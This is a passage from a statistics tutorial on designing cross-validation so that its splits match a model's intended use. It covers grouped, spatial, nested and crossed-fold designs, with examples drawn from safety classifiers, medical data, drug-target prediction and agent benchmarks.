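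His evidence comes from speech recordings of people with Parkinson's disease. For the feature he presents, each person's values were distributed significantly differently from everyone else's. Successive recordings from the same person were almost uncorrelated, with an average absolute correlation of 0.06, which he takes to show that a person's records are effectively independent. He also proposes another explanation for the high errors when Saeb's group held out whole people. Removing a person may remove part of the pattern that links features to diagnosis, so the predictor underfits.

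Varoquaux agrees that changing the split can measure a confound but can't fix it, and sees some truth in Little's warning about underfitting. But he argues that the intended use should decide the split. He treats the outcome as depending on the features and on a variable Z, which can record who the person is. To predict for new people, we should average the error over Z, so each person's data must stay on one side of the split. To forecast the course of an illness from a patient's own past, we should treat Z as known, so the patient's data must be on both sides. Saeb's group add that a random split would still be wrong for such a forecast, because the training data would include data from the patient's future.

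In their reply, Saeb's group assume that researchers recruit people at random from the target population, so that a person left out of training is, for practical purposes, no different from people outside the study. They accept that testing on held-out people may still be too lenient, because test data are re-used, but maintain that the resulting score is much more meaningful than an item-level one.

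Under the random-intercept model, both sides can be right about whether a person's records depend on each other, even though they seem to disagree. Once we know a person's entity effect, their scores differ only by independent noise, as Little says. If we don't know it, we can learn something about it from one score, and therefore something about the next score. We can't use Little's correlation of 0.06 to choose between these descriptions, because it measures whether successive recordings rise and fall together around the person's own average. In the random-intercept model, that correlation would be near zero even if 90 per cent of the total variance lay between people.

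They differ on where future records come from. If future records come from the same people as the training data, an item-level split is unbiased by Theorem 2.1, and Little's conclusion about it holds. But his model has a fixed list of people, so it never produces a new patient. When new patients have their own distributions, item-level folds no longer match the future records, and his defence of them fails.

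His objection that held-out people have different distributions also assumes that these people are fixed. Shimizu points out that unobserved differences between groups amount to a mixture of distributions. Before we know which person we will recruit, each person's records have the same overall distribution. One held-out person is unrepresentative, but the average over many randomly recruited people estimates the average over new people. With few people, that average is imprecise, as Little also warns, but it is still unbiased.

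The underfitting explanation doesn't justify the item-level score either. A tool for new patients won't have their records in its training data, so the loss of accuracy that Little describes is mostly part of the error the developer wants to measure. Only the loss from training on slightly fewer people is an artefact of the test.

Varoquaux and Saeb's group therefore have the better argument for a tool that will diagnose new patients. Little's model fits other uses, such as a chatbot that keeps receiving the same few hundred requests in the same proportions. Its future requests come from a fixed list, so holding out whole prompts would make the error look too high. Little also sensibly suggests running both kinds of split and, if the scores differ unexpectedly, looking for a confound and fixing it.

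### The same dispute over maps

Ecologists have had a similar argument about spatial prediction. They often measure something at scattered points, such as the amount of plant material in a forest, and train a model to predict it across the rest of the map. Nearby points tend to be alike, so a random split gives most test points close neighbours in the training data. Spatial cross-validation instead holds out whole blocks of land, or removes all training points within some distance of each test point.

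Roberts and colleagues recommend blocked splits wherever the data have such a structure. They simulated 100 landscapes, each with a species whose abundance depended on four environmental variables, and trained a random forest on each. To find the true error, they tested each model on the other 99 landscapes. Random splits gave error estimates that were far too low. Blocked splits gave much closer estimates, particularly when the researchers excluded test sites whose environment had no counterpart in the training data.

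That exclusion mattered because a block can contain all the examples of some condition. For example, holding out the only mountainous part of a region forces the model to make predictions for mountains from lowland data. Roberts and colleagues warn that the score is then too pessimistic for a model that won't have to extrapolate. They also accept that random splits may be fair when a model will predict only for the same places or individuals, so the case for blocking is narrower than their general recommendation suggests.

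Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, define the target as the error over all cells of one map. They took an existing map of forest biomass in a 928 by 1,642 kilometre part of the Amazon and treated it as the truth. They then drew a sample of 500 cells, trained a random forest on it, and compared several estimates of the model's error with its actual error over the whole map. They did this 500 times for each of three sampling methods.

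When the sampled cells were spread over the map, on a regular grid or at random, ordinary cross-validation was nearly unbiased. Both spatial methods overstated the error, and the one that removed all training points within 350 kilometres overstated it severely. When the cells came in clusters, ordinary cross-validation was too optimistic, because every test point had close neighbours in the training data but most of the map did not. The spatial methods were still too pessimistic, and by a larger margin.

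The two experiments are compatible because Roberts and colleagues measure the true error on new landscapes, while Wadoux and colleagues measure it on the rest of the same map. Theorem 2.1 supports blocks for a new landscape that resembles the old ones, and a random split for a map with randomly placed sample points. Wadoux and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that spatial cross-validation has no theoretical underpinning. Rabinowicz and Rosset criticize Roberts and colleagues for the opposite mistake, recommending blocks even when the model will only fill in the same map.

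Clustered samples are harder, because future points are farther from the training data than in a random split but closer than in a blocked one. Wadoux and colleagues suggest avoiding the problem by drawing a separate probability sample, in which every cell has a known, positive chance of selection. In their experiment, this gave unbiased estimates with little variation and needed no assumption about how neighbouring cells are related. According to Nowosad, Meyer and colleagues (2026), ecologists agree that such a sample is ideal but disagree about what to do without one.

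A chatbot company can often pick recent conversations at random, keep them out of training and tuning, have people label them, and score the finished filter on them. The sample will contain seen and unseen users in roughly their real proportions, so the company doesn't need to estimate the 70 per cent or choose between the two splits. The score is valid for the period the company sampled, and for later use only while users and their requests stay much the same.

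## How are the groups chosen and the cross-validation run?

A developer who can't label a fresh sample of real use has to build the test from existing data and decide what to hold out. A good start is to write one sentence about the intended use that names whatever will be new, such as "the filter will check requests from people who have never used the product". Here the people are new, so all of a person's requests go on the same side of the split. The held-out requests then have the same relation to the training data as future requests will, as Theorem 2.1 requires.

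Many datasets have several levels. A message belongs to a conversation, a conversation to an account, and an account to a company. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, a tutorial mainly for biomedical researchers, recommend writing down all the levels, picking the one the claim is about, and keeping all the data from each unit at that level together. If the claim is about new accounts but the test holds out only whole conversations, a predictor can still recognise a person from the same account's other conversations in training.

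*Leave-group-out cross-validation for latent gaussian models* (Liu, Van Niekerk and Rue, 2025) gives the example of students who belong to classes, schools and regions. "Predicting a grade" could mean predicting the grade of a new student in a known class, or of a student in a new class, a new school or a new region. Each meaning requires holding out a different group. A developer who wants to claim that a system can do two of these should run two tests and report both scores. Baygin and colleagues warn against averaging the two scores, because the test populations differ.

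### Merging linked records

Grouping records by account name or prompt number misses some related records. Red-teamers reword a prompt that worked, scripts fill one template with many topics, and developers translate prompts to cover more languages. A filter that has learned the label of one version can often label the other versions without learning anything general. Baygin and colleagues therefore recommend grouping each source record with everything derived from it before making any split.

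Suppose a filter's training data contain these eight prompts.

| Prompt | Text | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How do I open a locked door without the key? | A |
| 2 | I have no key, so how can I get a locked door open? | B |
| 3 | A Spanish translation of prompt 2 | C |
| 4 | Write a message from a bank asking for a password | C |
| 5 | Write a message from a courier asking for a card number | D |
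| 6 | How do I sharpen a kitchen knife? | E |
| 7 | Which flour makes the best bread? | E |
| 8 | Explain how vaccines work | F |

There are five links. Prompts 1 and 2 are paraphrases, prompt 3 is a translation of prompt 2, prompts 3 and 4 come from one account, prompts 4 and 5 share a template, and prompts 6 and 7 come from another account. The developer starts with each of the eight prompts in its own group, then goes through the links in any order, merging the two groups that each link joins. This leaves three groups: prompts 1 to 5, prompts 6 and 7, and prompt 8. In graph theory, these are the connected components of the network of links.

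Prompts 1 and 5 share no wording, template or account, but they belong in the same group because a chain of linked prompts connects them. Putting them on opposite sides of a split would separate at least one linked pair in that chain. These are the smallest groups that keep every linked pair together.

Chains like this can pull most of a dataset into one group, and here one group already holds five of the eight prompts. The developer can shrink the groups by ignoring any link that future prompts will also have with the training data. If the filter will serve only existing accounts, a shared account is no reason to merge prompts. Without the account links, the groups are prompts 1 to 3, prompts 4 and 5, and three single prompts. The developer can instead delete a record that joins two clusters. Deleting prompt 3 leaves four groups, the largest with two prompts. If shared accounts and templates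 link nearly all the prompts, the developer has to hold out both accounts and templates at once, which needs a different design.

Grouping paraphrases also requires a cutoff for how similar two prompts must be to count as linked. A looser cutoff creates more links and larger groups. No single cutoff is correct, but the developer can run the test with two and compare the results. Baygin and colleagues suggest checking any choice of unit in a similar way, by repeating the test one level higher. A marked drop in the score suggests that the original split tested an easier problem.

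### Four procedures

Grouped k-fold has four steps:

1. Label every record with its merged group.
2. Take the groups from largest to smallest, and put each in the fold that has the fewest records so far.
3. Fit the whole system on all the folds but one, and predict the records in the remaining fold.
4. Repeat step 3 until every record has a prediction from a system that was fitted without its group.

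Leave-one-group-out gives each group its own fold, so step 2 isn't needed. Repeated grouped hold-out replaces folds with repeated random draws. Each time, it holds out a fixed share of the groups, fits on the rest, and tests on the held-out groups. Grouped folds with balanced labels change only step 2, by putting each group in the fold that keeps the shares of positive and negative records most even across folds.

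The table shows what each procedure costs for the earlier example of 50 red-teamers.

| Procedure | When it suits | Fits needed | Fits for 50 red-teamers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped k-fold | Many groups, none of them dominant | k | 5 with five folds |
| Leave-one-group-out | Few groups, or a need for each group's own score | One per group | 50 |
| Repeated grouped hold-out | Many groups, and a wish to set the test size or see how much the draw matters | One per draw | 20 with twenty draws |
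| Grouped folds with balanced labels | A rare label concentrated in some groups | k | 5 with five folds |

Repeated hold-out covers the groups unevenly. Five draws of ten red-teamers from a pool of 50 take as many fits as five folds, but on average they leave about a third of the red-teamers untested and test some of the others several times. However, the developer can add as many draws as they like. Testing every possible pair of red-teamers would take 1,225 fits, whereas a few dozen random draws give similar results.

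Balancing has limits because each group must stay whole. If only four of the 50 red-teamers wrote any harmful requests, at least one of five folds will contain none. The method in scikit-learn places the groups with the most lopsided labels first and never moves a group afterwards, so it can miss a perfect balance even when one exists. The scikit-learn manual recommends plain grouped k-fold when the groups already have similar label shares.

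The library's defaults can also split up a developer's groups. Its basic function for a single train–test split has no option for groups, and its cross-validation splits by item if the developer specifies only the number of folds. In version 1.5, grouped k-fold isn't random, so repeating it produces the same folds.

"The whole system" in step 3 includes any step that learns from data, such as filling in missing values or choosing features. Baygin and colleagues illustrate this with a constructed example of 60 records that have random labels and 10,000 meaningless features. Accuracy is 93.3 per cent if researchers choose the most promising features using all 60 records before making the folds, but 51.7 per cent if they choose features again within each training set, close to the 50 per cent expected with random labels. Grouping the folds correctly wouldn't have prevented this error.

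### Tuning inside the training groups

Most systems have hyperparameters, settings that the fitting procedure doesn't learn, such as how strongly to penalise large weights in a probe. Safety classifiers also need a decision threshold, the score above which they raise an alarm. Developers usually choose both by comparing performance on held-out data, which then no longer gives a fair estimate of how well the chosen settings perform.

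Nested cross-validation solves this with two loops. The inner loop chooses the settings using only the outer training groups, and the outer loop tests the result on groups that were not used to choose the settings.

```
divide the groups into outer folds
for each outer fold:
    outer_train = all records outside this fold
    divide the groups in outer_train into inner folds
    for each candidate setting:
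        for each inner fold:
            fit the whole system on the other inner folds
            predict the records in this inner fold
        score the setting on its inner predictions
    best = the setting with the best inner score
    threshold = the cutoff that works best on best's inner predictions
    refit the whole system on outer_train, using best
    predict the outer fold once, using threshold
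compute the reported score from the outer predictions
```

Nested cross-validation with K outer folds, k inner folds and c candidate settings takes K(kc + 1) model fits. For example, five outer folds, four inner folds and 20 candidates take 405 fits, compared with five for five-fold grouped cross-validation with fixed settings.

The inner folds, which are used to choose settings, should also keep each group whole. If the outer folds hold out whole users but the inner folds divide each user's records at random, the inner loop will favour settings that help the system recognise individual users. The outer score will still be a valid estimate of performance on new users, but the system being tested will have badly chosen settings.

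The outer score measures the performance of the whole procedure, including the search for settings, which may pick different settings in each outer fold. To build the system for release, the developer runs the inner loop once more on all the data and fits the system with the winning settings. Baygin and colleagues point out that this final fit produces no new performance estimate, so the outer score is still the one to report.

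Nested cross-validation is harder when prompts are edited by hand. Suppose an engineer uses a language model to judge whether requests are harmful, reads its mistakes, and rewrites its instructions to fix them. This is tuning, but the engineer can't repeat it independently in each of five outer folds, because they will remember the mistakes they saw in earlier folds. An automatic prompt optimiser can start afresh in each fold. For manual editing, the practical solution is to set aside some whole groups before anyone reads a transcript, edit the prompt using only the others, and test once at the end. If the result leads to another edit, the groups set aside have become development data, and the next test needs new ones.

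A system with every setting fixed in advance doesn't need the inner loop. An ordinary grouped test is then enough.

### Does choosing settings on whole domains help?

The most direct evidence about the inner split comes from research on image recognition. In domain generalization, researchers train a classifier on several kinds of image, called domains, and test it on another. They might train it on photographs, paintings and cartoons, then test it on sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*) noticed that many papers in this field didn't explain how the hyperparameters were chosen, and that some might have used the test domain to choose them. They trained 45,900 neural networks to compare nine training algorithms on seven datasets.

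For each algorithm and test domain, they drew 20 random settings and chose the best one in three ways. The first used held-out images pooled from all the training domains, which amounts to an item-level inner split. The second used leave-one-domain-out cross-validation among the training domains. The third, an "oracle", used images from the test domain, which a real developer wouldn't have.

With ordinary training, the models chosen using the pooled set averaged 67.0 per cent accuracy on the new domain, compared with 63.8 for leave-one-domain-out and 68.9 for the oracle. Holding out whole domains led to worse choices than using the pooled set, but most of the difference came from Colored MNIST, a set of coloured digits in which the relation between image and label changes with the domain. Accuracy on that dataset was 52.0 per cent with the pooled set and 34.2 with leave-one-domain-out. Across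 the other six datasets, the average gap was only about 0.8 points.

These results are consistent with the finding that item-level splits overstate performance on new entities. Scores can be too high for every setting and still rank the settings correctly, which is all that tuning requires. Leave-one-domain-out is also at a disadvantage when there are few domains. With three training domains, each inner model is trained on only two, and the best setting for two domains may not be the best for three. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz didn't test this explanation, and they cautioned that their result doesn't mean the pooled set is the right way to tune.

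Later papers also found faults with the pooled set. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reported that versions of a model with high accuracy on the pooled set often did poorly on the new domain, and attributed this to misleading correlations in the validation images. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) kept the pooled set, mainly to avoid using test data, but called better selection an open problem. With only one training domain, no domain can be left out, so *Crafting Distribution Shifts for Validation and Training in Single Source Domain Generalization* (2024) altered the validation images artificially, and this selected better models than unaltered images did.

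Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tried to design a better rule for choosing settings. The rule starts with 64 candidates, keeps the 16 with the best pooled scores, and runs leave-one-domain-out on the training domains. It then picks the setting with the highest average accuracy minus the standard deviation across domains, which favors settings that do consistently well. Zaveri developed the rule on two image datasets and froze it before looking at results from two others, which had 14 test domains between them.

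The rule gained 0.097 percentage points over the pooled set alone (95 per cent interval −0.685 to +0.960), doing better on five domains and worse on nine. The interval is too wide to show that the methods are equally good, but it gives no reason to expect a reliable gain. An earlier experiment in the same paper used reviews of four types of product as the domains. Choosing settings by a mixture of average and worst-domain accuracy lowered accuracy on the new product type by 0.34 points and required three inner fits per candidate instead of one.

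All these experiments had few domains. When a filter's training data come from hundreds of writers, an inner grouped split removes only a small share of them at a time, so the handicap nearly disappears. Ordinary inner splits still risk favouring settings that help the filter recognise individuals. In the Black Friday experiment by Rabinowicz and Rosset, with 100 customers in the training data, ordinary cross-validation picked the wrong model for new customers. Inner grouped splits are therefore the better default for users and prompts. With three or four source datasets, the evidence doesn't clearly favour either inner split. The developer should choose one in advance, because trying both and keeping the one with the better outer score would be tuning on the test groups.

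### Averaging by record or by entity

Once every record has a held-out prediction, the developer has to combine the predictions, and if the groups are unequal, the choice of method affects the result. Suppose a test on three new users gives these results.

| User | Records | Correct predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 72 | 90% |
| B | 15 | 9 | 60% |
| C | 5 | 2 | 40% |

Averaging by record gives 83 correct out of 100, or 83 per cent. Averaging by user gives (90 + 60 + 40)/3, or about 63 per cent. The average by record estimates accuracy on a random request from new users, provided that heavy users remain as common as they are here, so a company worried about total errors needs this figure. A company worried about failing some of its users needs the average by user, which estimates the accuracy that a random new user will experience.

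Software often averages the fold accuracies instead. If A is in one fold and B and C are in another, the fold accuracies are 90 and 55 per cent, which average 72.5 per cent. If A and B share a fold and C is alone, the average is about 63 per cent, even if every prediction stays the same. Because the average depends on an arbitrary allocation to folds, it's better to save the individual predictions and average them by record or by user.

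The choice of weights can change which method looks better. Zaveri's rule gained 0.444 points on the dataset with four test domains and lost 0.251 on the dataset with ten. Weighting the datasets equally, as Zaveri had planned, gives a gain of 0.097. Weighting the 14 domains equally would give a loss of about 0.05. Neither figure differs reliably from zero, but a developer who chose the weights after seeing both could report whichever result looked better.

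AUC is harder to average by entity because it's undefined for any entity whose records all have the same label, such as the user in the opening example who rejected every answer. Setting it to 0.5 would wrongly report chance performance when AUC couldn't be calculated.

Leaving out entities that have only one label changes what the average measures. Suppose the classifier scores user A's positive record 0.9 and negative record 0.8, and user B's positive record 0.3 and negative record 0.2. User C has only a negative record, which scores 0.5. A and B each have an AUC of 1, so the average over users with both labels is also 1. Pooling all five records gives six pairs of a positive and a negative record. The positive record at 0.9 scores above all three negatives, but the one at 0.3 scores above only the negative at 0.2, so the pooled AUC is 4/6, or 0.67. If the product will apply one threshold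 to all users, the pooled figure is the relevant one, because no single threshold separates these positives from these negatives.

Pooling scores in cross-validation can be misleading because they come from several fitted models. A score of 0.7 from one model may mean the same as 0.5 from another, so comparing them can artificially lower the AUC. scikit-learn's manual warns against measuring performance on pooled predictions, while Baygin and colleagues generally prefer a pooled curve because it is more transparent. A reasonable compromise is to use folds that each contain several entities and both labels, compute the AUC within each fold, and average the results. This compares only scores from the same model, and entities with a single label still contribute.

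Leave-one-group-out can't produce a test set with both attacks and harmless text when each source dataset contains only one of the two. The developer can hold out one dataset of each kind together, or choose a threshold using the training groups and report the share of attacks caught and the share of harmless prompts flagged.

### Shortcuts that avoid refitting

Leave-one-group-out becomes expensive when there are thousands of groups and many candidate models. Qiu, Lake and colleagues (2024), in *Fast leave-one-cluster-out cross-validation using clustered Network Information Criterion (NICc)*, approximate its result from a single fit. They measure error by deviance, which is −2 times the log of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcomes. Their criterion is:

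NICc = −2L + 2 × trace(J⁻¹K)

L is the log-likelihood, the log of the probability that the fitted model gives to its training outcomes. L overstates how good the model is, and the second term corrects for this. J measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves around its peak. K measures how strongly the clusters pull on the model's parameters. With one parameter, the trace is K/J.

The pull of a record is the slope of its log-likelihood with respect to the parameter. S is the sum of the pulls within a cluster, and K is the sum of S² over all clusters. If we remove a cluster and refit, the parameter moves by about S/J in the direction that fits the cluster less well, which lowers the cluster's log-likelihood by about S²/J. Summed over all clusters, the log-likelihood falls by about K/J. Deviance is −2 times the log-likelihood, so it rises by about 2K/J.

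The older Network Information Criterion squares each record's pull separately, while the clustered version sums the pulls within a cluster before squaring. For a cluster of ten records that each pull with strength 1 in the same direction, the older criterion adds 10 to K and the clustered version adds 10², or 100. The clustered penalty is therefore larger when records in a cluster resemble each other.

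We can check the formula on the earlier example of ten users and a predictor that always guesses the average. Converted to expected squared error, the older criterion gives 0.964, the same as holding out single scores, and the clustered criterion gives 1.044, close to the 1.061 from holding out each user in turn.

In simulations with 50 clusters, Qiu and colleagues found that the clustered criterion was closer to leave-one-group-out cross-validation than the widely used AIC and BIC were. Stronger clustering made AIC and BIC less accurate, but not the clustered criterion. They also predicted deaths in a neonatal intensive care unit from 65,353 daily records of 2,964 infants. Leaving out each infant in turn was too slow even for a benchmark, so they used 100 grouped folds instead. With the clustered criterion, they selected the same first nine variables, in the same order, as with the grouped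 folds. BIC also did well on this dataset, so the example is weaker evidence for the clustered criterion than the simulations are.

The method requires a model whose log-likelihood has a second derivative, such as logistic regression, so it doesn't work with random forests. It approximates deviance, so a developer who needs accuracy or AUC still has to run the folds.

Liu and colleagues offer a shortcut for cross-validating latent Gaussian models. In these models, each record's outcome depends on a linear predictor, which is a sum of normally distributed effects such as a user effect and a time trend. For each record in turn, the method removes a group of records around it, predicts that record from the rest, and takes the log of the probability given to its actual outcome. The score is the average of these logs over all records. Instead of refitting the model for each group, the method fits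 it once to all the data and subtracts the removed records' contribution from the result. They compared the approximation with long, near-exact simulations for ten classes of ten records, and the two agreed closely for three types of outcome.

The method can also form the groups itself:

1. Fit the model and calculate the correlations between the records' linear predictors.
2. For the record to predict, sort all records by the absolute size of their correlation with it.
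3. Treat records with exactly the same absolute correlation as one set, so that ties stay together.
4. Remove the m sets with the highest correlations, including the record itself.

In the simulation, all records in a class had the same linear predictor, so with m = 1 the method removed the whole class. In a time series, it removes neighbouring moments before and after the test point. Liu and colleagues recommend an m of 2 or 3 unless the intended use suggests another value, but they accept that the choice is arbitrary.

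They applied the method to 127,224 monthly records of dengue fever in Brazil, whose overlapping months, years and regions make groups hard to define by hand. Leaving out single records favoured models that included access to water supply. Leaving out automatically chosen groups mostly favoured models that included urbanization, though the differences were small.

The automatic groups reflect only the dependence that the model includes. A model with user effects but no information about wording would leave paraphrases by different users on opposite sides of the split. The groups also change with the model, so a fair comparison of models has to use the same groups for all of them. Liu and colleagues present automatic grouping as a default for complex data, not as a replacement for groups designed for a particular use. If the developer already knows that the product will meet new users, they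 can define the groups by user instead, and the calculation is just as fast.

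## How are two kinds of entity held out at once?

When every user marks every prompt, holding out only whole users or only whole prompts leaves every member of the other group in the training data. To measure how well a predictor forecasts a new user's mark on a new prompt, the developer has to hold out users and prompts together.

### Four settings

Suppose a company records whether AI agents succeed (1) or fail (0) at coding tasks, and wants to predict the results it doesn't have. So far it has eight results, from three agents and three tasks.

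| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | *new task* |
| Agent 2 | 1 | *both seen* | 0 | *new task* |
| Agent 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | *new task* |
| Agent 4 | *new agent* | *new agent* | *new agent* | *both new* |

Agent 2 hasn't attempted task 2, but it has attempted other tasks, and other agents have attempted task 2, so both are seen. Task 4 is new because no agent has attempted it, and agent 4 is new because it hasn't attempted any task. To fill a gap in its table, the company needs a predictor that works when the agent and task are both seen. To forecast how next month's agent will do on today's benchmark, the company needs a predictor that works for new agents. If the benchmark will also have new tasks, the predictor must work when both are new.

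Much of the research on these settings concerns drugs and the proteins they act on, called targets. *A Comparative Study of Pairwise Learning Methods based on Kernel Ridge Regression* (Stock, Pahikkala and colleagues, 2018) calls the settings A to D. *Toward more realistic drug–target interaction predictions* (Pahikkala, Airola and colleagues, 2014) calls them S1 to S4. Park and Marcotte use three classes, C1 to C3, according to *Evaluation of knowledge graph embedding approaches for drug-drug interaction prediction* (Celebi, Uyar and colleagues, 2019).

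| What is new | Stock and colleagues | Pahikkala and colleagues | Park and Marcotte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | A | S1 | C1 |
| The row (an agent or drug) | B | S2 | C2 |
| The column (a task or target) | C | S3 | C2 |
| Both | D | S4 | C3 |

Park and Marcotte predict whether two proteins interact. They need only three classes because both entities are of the same kind. A leaderboard that pits two agents against each other has the same structure.

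The two middle labels aren't consistent across papers. *Generalized vec trick for fast learning of pairwise kernel models* (Viljanen, Airola and Pahikkala, 2020) uses Setting 2 for a new target and Setting 3 for a new drug. *Efficient Pairwise Learning Using Kernel Ridge Regression* (Stock, Pahikkala and colleagues, 2016) labels the settings A to D, but in its drug experiments Setting B leaves out a target. Readers who compare scores from two papers should therefore check which entity was new in each.

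### Crossing the folds

An item-level split tests the both-seen setting, and a grouped split tests a new row or a new column. To test the both-new setting, the developer crosses two sets of folds:

```
divide the agents into 5 folds
divide the tasks into 5 folds
for each agent fold:
    for each task fold:
        test  = cells in both this agent fold and this task fold
        train = cells in neither of them
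        set aside all other cells
        fit the whole system on train, then predict test
```

Each of the 25 rounds tests one fifth of the tasks on one fifth of the agents, which is 4 per cent of the cells. It trains on 64 per cent (four fifths of four fifths) and sets aside the remaining 32 per cent. With 50 agents and 100 tasks, that means 200 test cells, 3,200 training cells and 1,600 cells set aside. After all 25 rounds, every cell has one prediction.

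Each cell set aside pairs a held-out agent with a training task, or a held-out task with a training agent. Training on these cells would mean that the held-out agent or task was no longer unseen. Adding them to the test would mix in easier predictions, because one member of each pair already appears in the training data.

However, the developer can score these cells separately. Half of them (16 per cent of the table) pair a new agent with a seen task, and the other half pair a seen agent with a new task. One fit therefore gives scores for three settings, and holding back a few random cells from the training block gives a score for the fourth. Celebi and colleagues do something similar with pairs of drugs, using one training set in each fold to test pairs with one new drug and pairs with two. Using the same fit saves computing time and makes the scores easier to compare, since the amount of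 training data is the same for each.

More folds leave more data for training but require more fits. With three folds each way, each model trains on 44 per cent of the cells and nine fits are needed. With ten folds each way, each trains on 81 per cent and 100 fits are needed. Tuning adds many more fits, because the inner folds should also hold out both kinds of entity. With five outer folds each way, four inner folds each way and 20 candidate settings, nested cross-validation takes 25 × (16 × 20 + 1) = 8,025 fits, compared with 405 when only one kind of entity is new.

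### Which models can predict for a new entity?

The Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, gives each agent an ability and each task a difficulty:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

An agent with ability 1 has a 73 per cent chance of success on a task of difficulty 0, 50 per cent on a task of difficulty 1 and 27 per cent on a task of difficulty 2. The analyst estimates the abilities and difficulties from the table of results. If the agent and the task both have other results in the table, the model can fill in a missing cell by combining the agent's ability, estimated from its other tasks, with the task's difficulty, estimated from other agents.

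A new task has no results from which to estimate its difficulty. The analyst can assume an average difficulty, but then each agent gets the same predicted probability on every new task. The model can still rank the agents, but it can't distinguish hard new tasks from easy ones. If the agents are new as well, every agent-task pair gets the same probability and the AUC is 0.5.

Pahikkala, Numminen and colleagues (2025) give an argument in *Interaction Concordance Index* that covers any method whose only information about an entity is its name. Suppose two tasks are missing from the training data. Swapping their names changes nothing in that data, so a fitting procedure without randomness produces the same predictor either way. That predictor therefore gives both tasks the same prediction for any given agent. A procedure that assigns random values to new tasks can give them different predictions,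 but those differences can be accurate only by luck.

The argument applies to matrix factorization, a common method in recommender systems. It estimates a list of numbers for each agent and each task, and multiplies the two lists to predict a result. Unlike the Rasch model, it can represent an agent that does well on some hard tasks and badly on easier ones. But it cannot estimate a list for an entity that has no results, so it is no better than the Rasch model for such entities.

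Features solve this problem. Suppose the analyst finds that a task's difficulty is roughly the base-2 logarithm of the minutes a person needs for it, minus 2. A new task that takes a person eight minutes then has a predicted difficulty of 1, and one that takes two minutes has −1. An agent with ability 1 has a 50 per cent chance of completing the longer task and an 88 per cent chance of completing the shorter one. The remaining error depends on how much of the difficulty the features don't explain.

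| What is new | Features needed to tell new entities apart | What the Rasch model can do without them |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | None | Rank agents and tasks |
| The agent | Agent features | Rank tasks, in the same order for every new agent |
| The task | Task features | Rank agents, in the same order for every new task |
| Both | Both | Give every cell the same probability |

Pahikkala and colleagues observed the same pattern in their drug data. Their predictor used similarities between drugs and similarities between targets. When they removed the target similarities, so that each target resembled only itself, the predictor still did reasonably well on new drugs but fell to chance on new targets. When they removed the drug similarities instead, the results were reversed. When both the drug and the target were new, the predictor needed both kinds of similarity.

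A predictor can have a high AUC in the new-agent setting without being able to assess new agents. For example, a Rasch model without agent features can rank agent-task pairs well because some tasks are easier than others. Within any one task, it gives all new agents the same score, so the AUC for that task is 0.5. A company choosing between new agents should therefore calculate the AUC within each task.

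The Rasch model also ranks seen agents in the same order on every task, so it can't identify an agent that is best only at certain tasks. This limitation may not show in the overall score. Viljanen and colleagues found that predictors that add a drug score to a target score did surprisingly well on several biological datasets, even though such a predictor picks the same best drug for every target.

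A few results on a new task can also help, because the task is then no longer unseen. Stock and colleagues tested this on 68 drugs, predicting how strongly one chosen drug would bind to unseen proteins. They had plentiful data on the other drugs and varied the number of results for the chosen one. The other drugs' data helped a lot when the chosen drug had few results, but stopped helping once it had about 150.

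### How much harder is the both-new setting?

Pahikkala and colleagues compared the four settings on six datasets. They used kernel ridge regression, which predicts a pair's outcome from the outcomes of similar pairs and applies a penalty to keep the fit smooth. They ran five-fold cross-validation when at most one entity in a test pair was new, and split each kind of entity into three folds when both were new. They tuned the penalty with nested cross-validation in every setting.

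The score is the concordance index, the probability that the predictor puts two pairs with different outcomes in the right order. For yes-or-no outcomes, it equals the AUC. The table shows three of the datasets. The ion-channel dataset records only whether a drug and a target interact, while the two kinase datasets (kinases are a family of proteins) record how strongly they bind.

| What is new | Ion channels | Kinases, Davis data | Kinases, Metz data |
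|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.964 | 0.883 | 0.793 |
| The drug | 0.802 | 0.748 | 0.736 |
| The target | 0.940 | 0.861 | 0.666 |
| Both | 0.678 | 0.670 | 0.592 |

New drugs were harder than new targets in the Davis data, which cover 68 drugs and 442 targets. New targets were harder in the Metz data, which have about nine times as many drugs as targets. This suggests that a predictor generalises better to the kind of entity that is more numerous in its training data. But new drugs were also much harder in the ion-channel data, which have almost equal numbers of each. Stock and colleagues suggest that the quality of the similarity measures matters too.

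The concordance index can make a weak predictor look useful when few pairs interact. Pahikkala and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on how many of the top-ranked pairs interact. A random predictor would score about 0.03 for ion channels, the share of pairs that interact. Their predictor scored 0.765 when both the drug and the target had been seen in training, 0.258 for new drugs and 0.189 when both were new. It scored 0.796 for new targets, slightly higher than when both had been seen, so testing on seen drugs and targets isn't always easiest.

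Part of the drop in the both-new setting comes from the design of the test. Splitting both drugs and targets into three folds leaves 44 per cent of the cells for training, compared with 80 per cent in the other settings. Stock and colleagues used the same ion-channel data and a similar method, but left out only one drug and one target at a time. Their score fell from 0.972 to 0.769, a drop of 0.20 compared with 0.29 for Pahikkala and colleagues. The comparison is rough because Stock and colleagues report the score for the best penalty without nested cross-validation, so their score is somewhat optimistic. Even so, a both-new score from a few large folds probably understates how well a system trained on the whole table would do.

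Pahikkala and colleagues also compared nested cross-validation with simple cross-validation, which uses the same folds to choose the settings and to report the score. On the ion-channel data, the simple scores were too high, especially when both entities were new. On the full Davis data, where the penalty was the only setting to choose, the two methods agreed closely. The researchers then cut the Davis data to 500 random pairs and selected features one at a time from 30,056 candidates. The simple score soon rose well above the accuracy on 10,000 other pairs, while the nested score settled close to that accuracy. Nesting is therefore most necessary when the dataset is small and there are many choices to make.

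### Leave-one-out without refitting

Leaving out one agent and one task at a time keeps nearly all the data for training, but it needs a separate fit for each agent–task pair. Stock and colleagues compared the settings on four drug–target datasets. The largest has 445 drugs and 664 targets, so it would need 295,480 fits for each candidate penalty. With kernel ridge regression, a formula can replace these fits.

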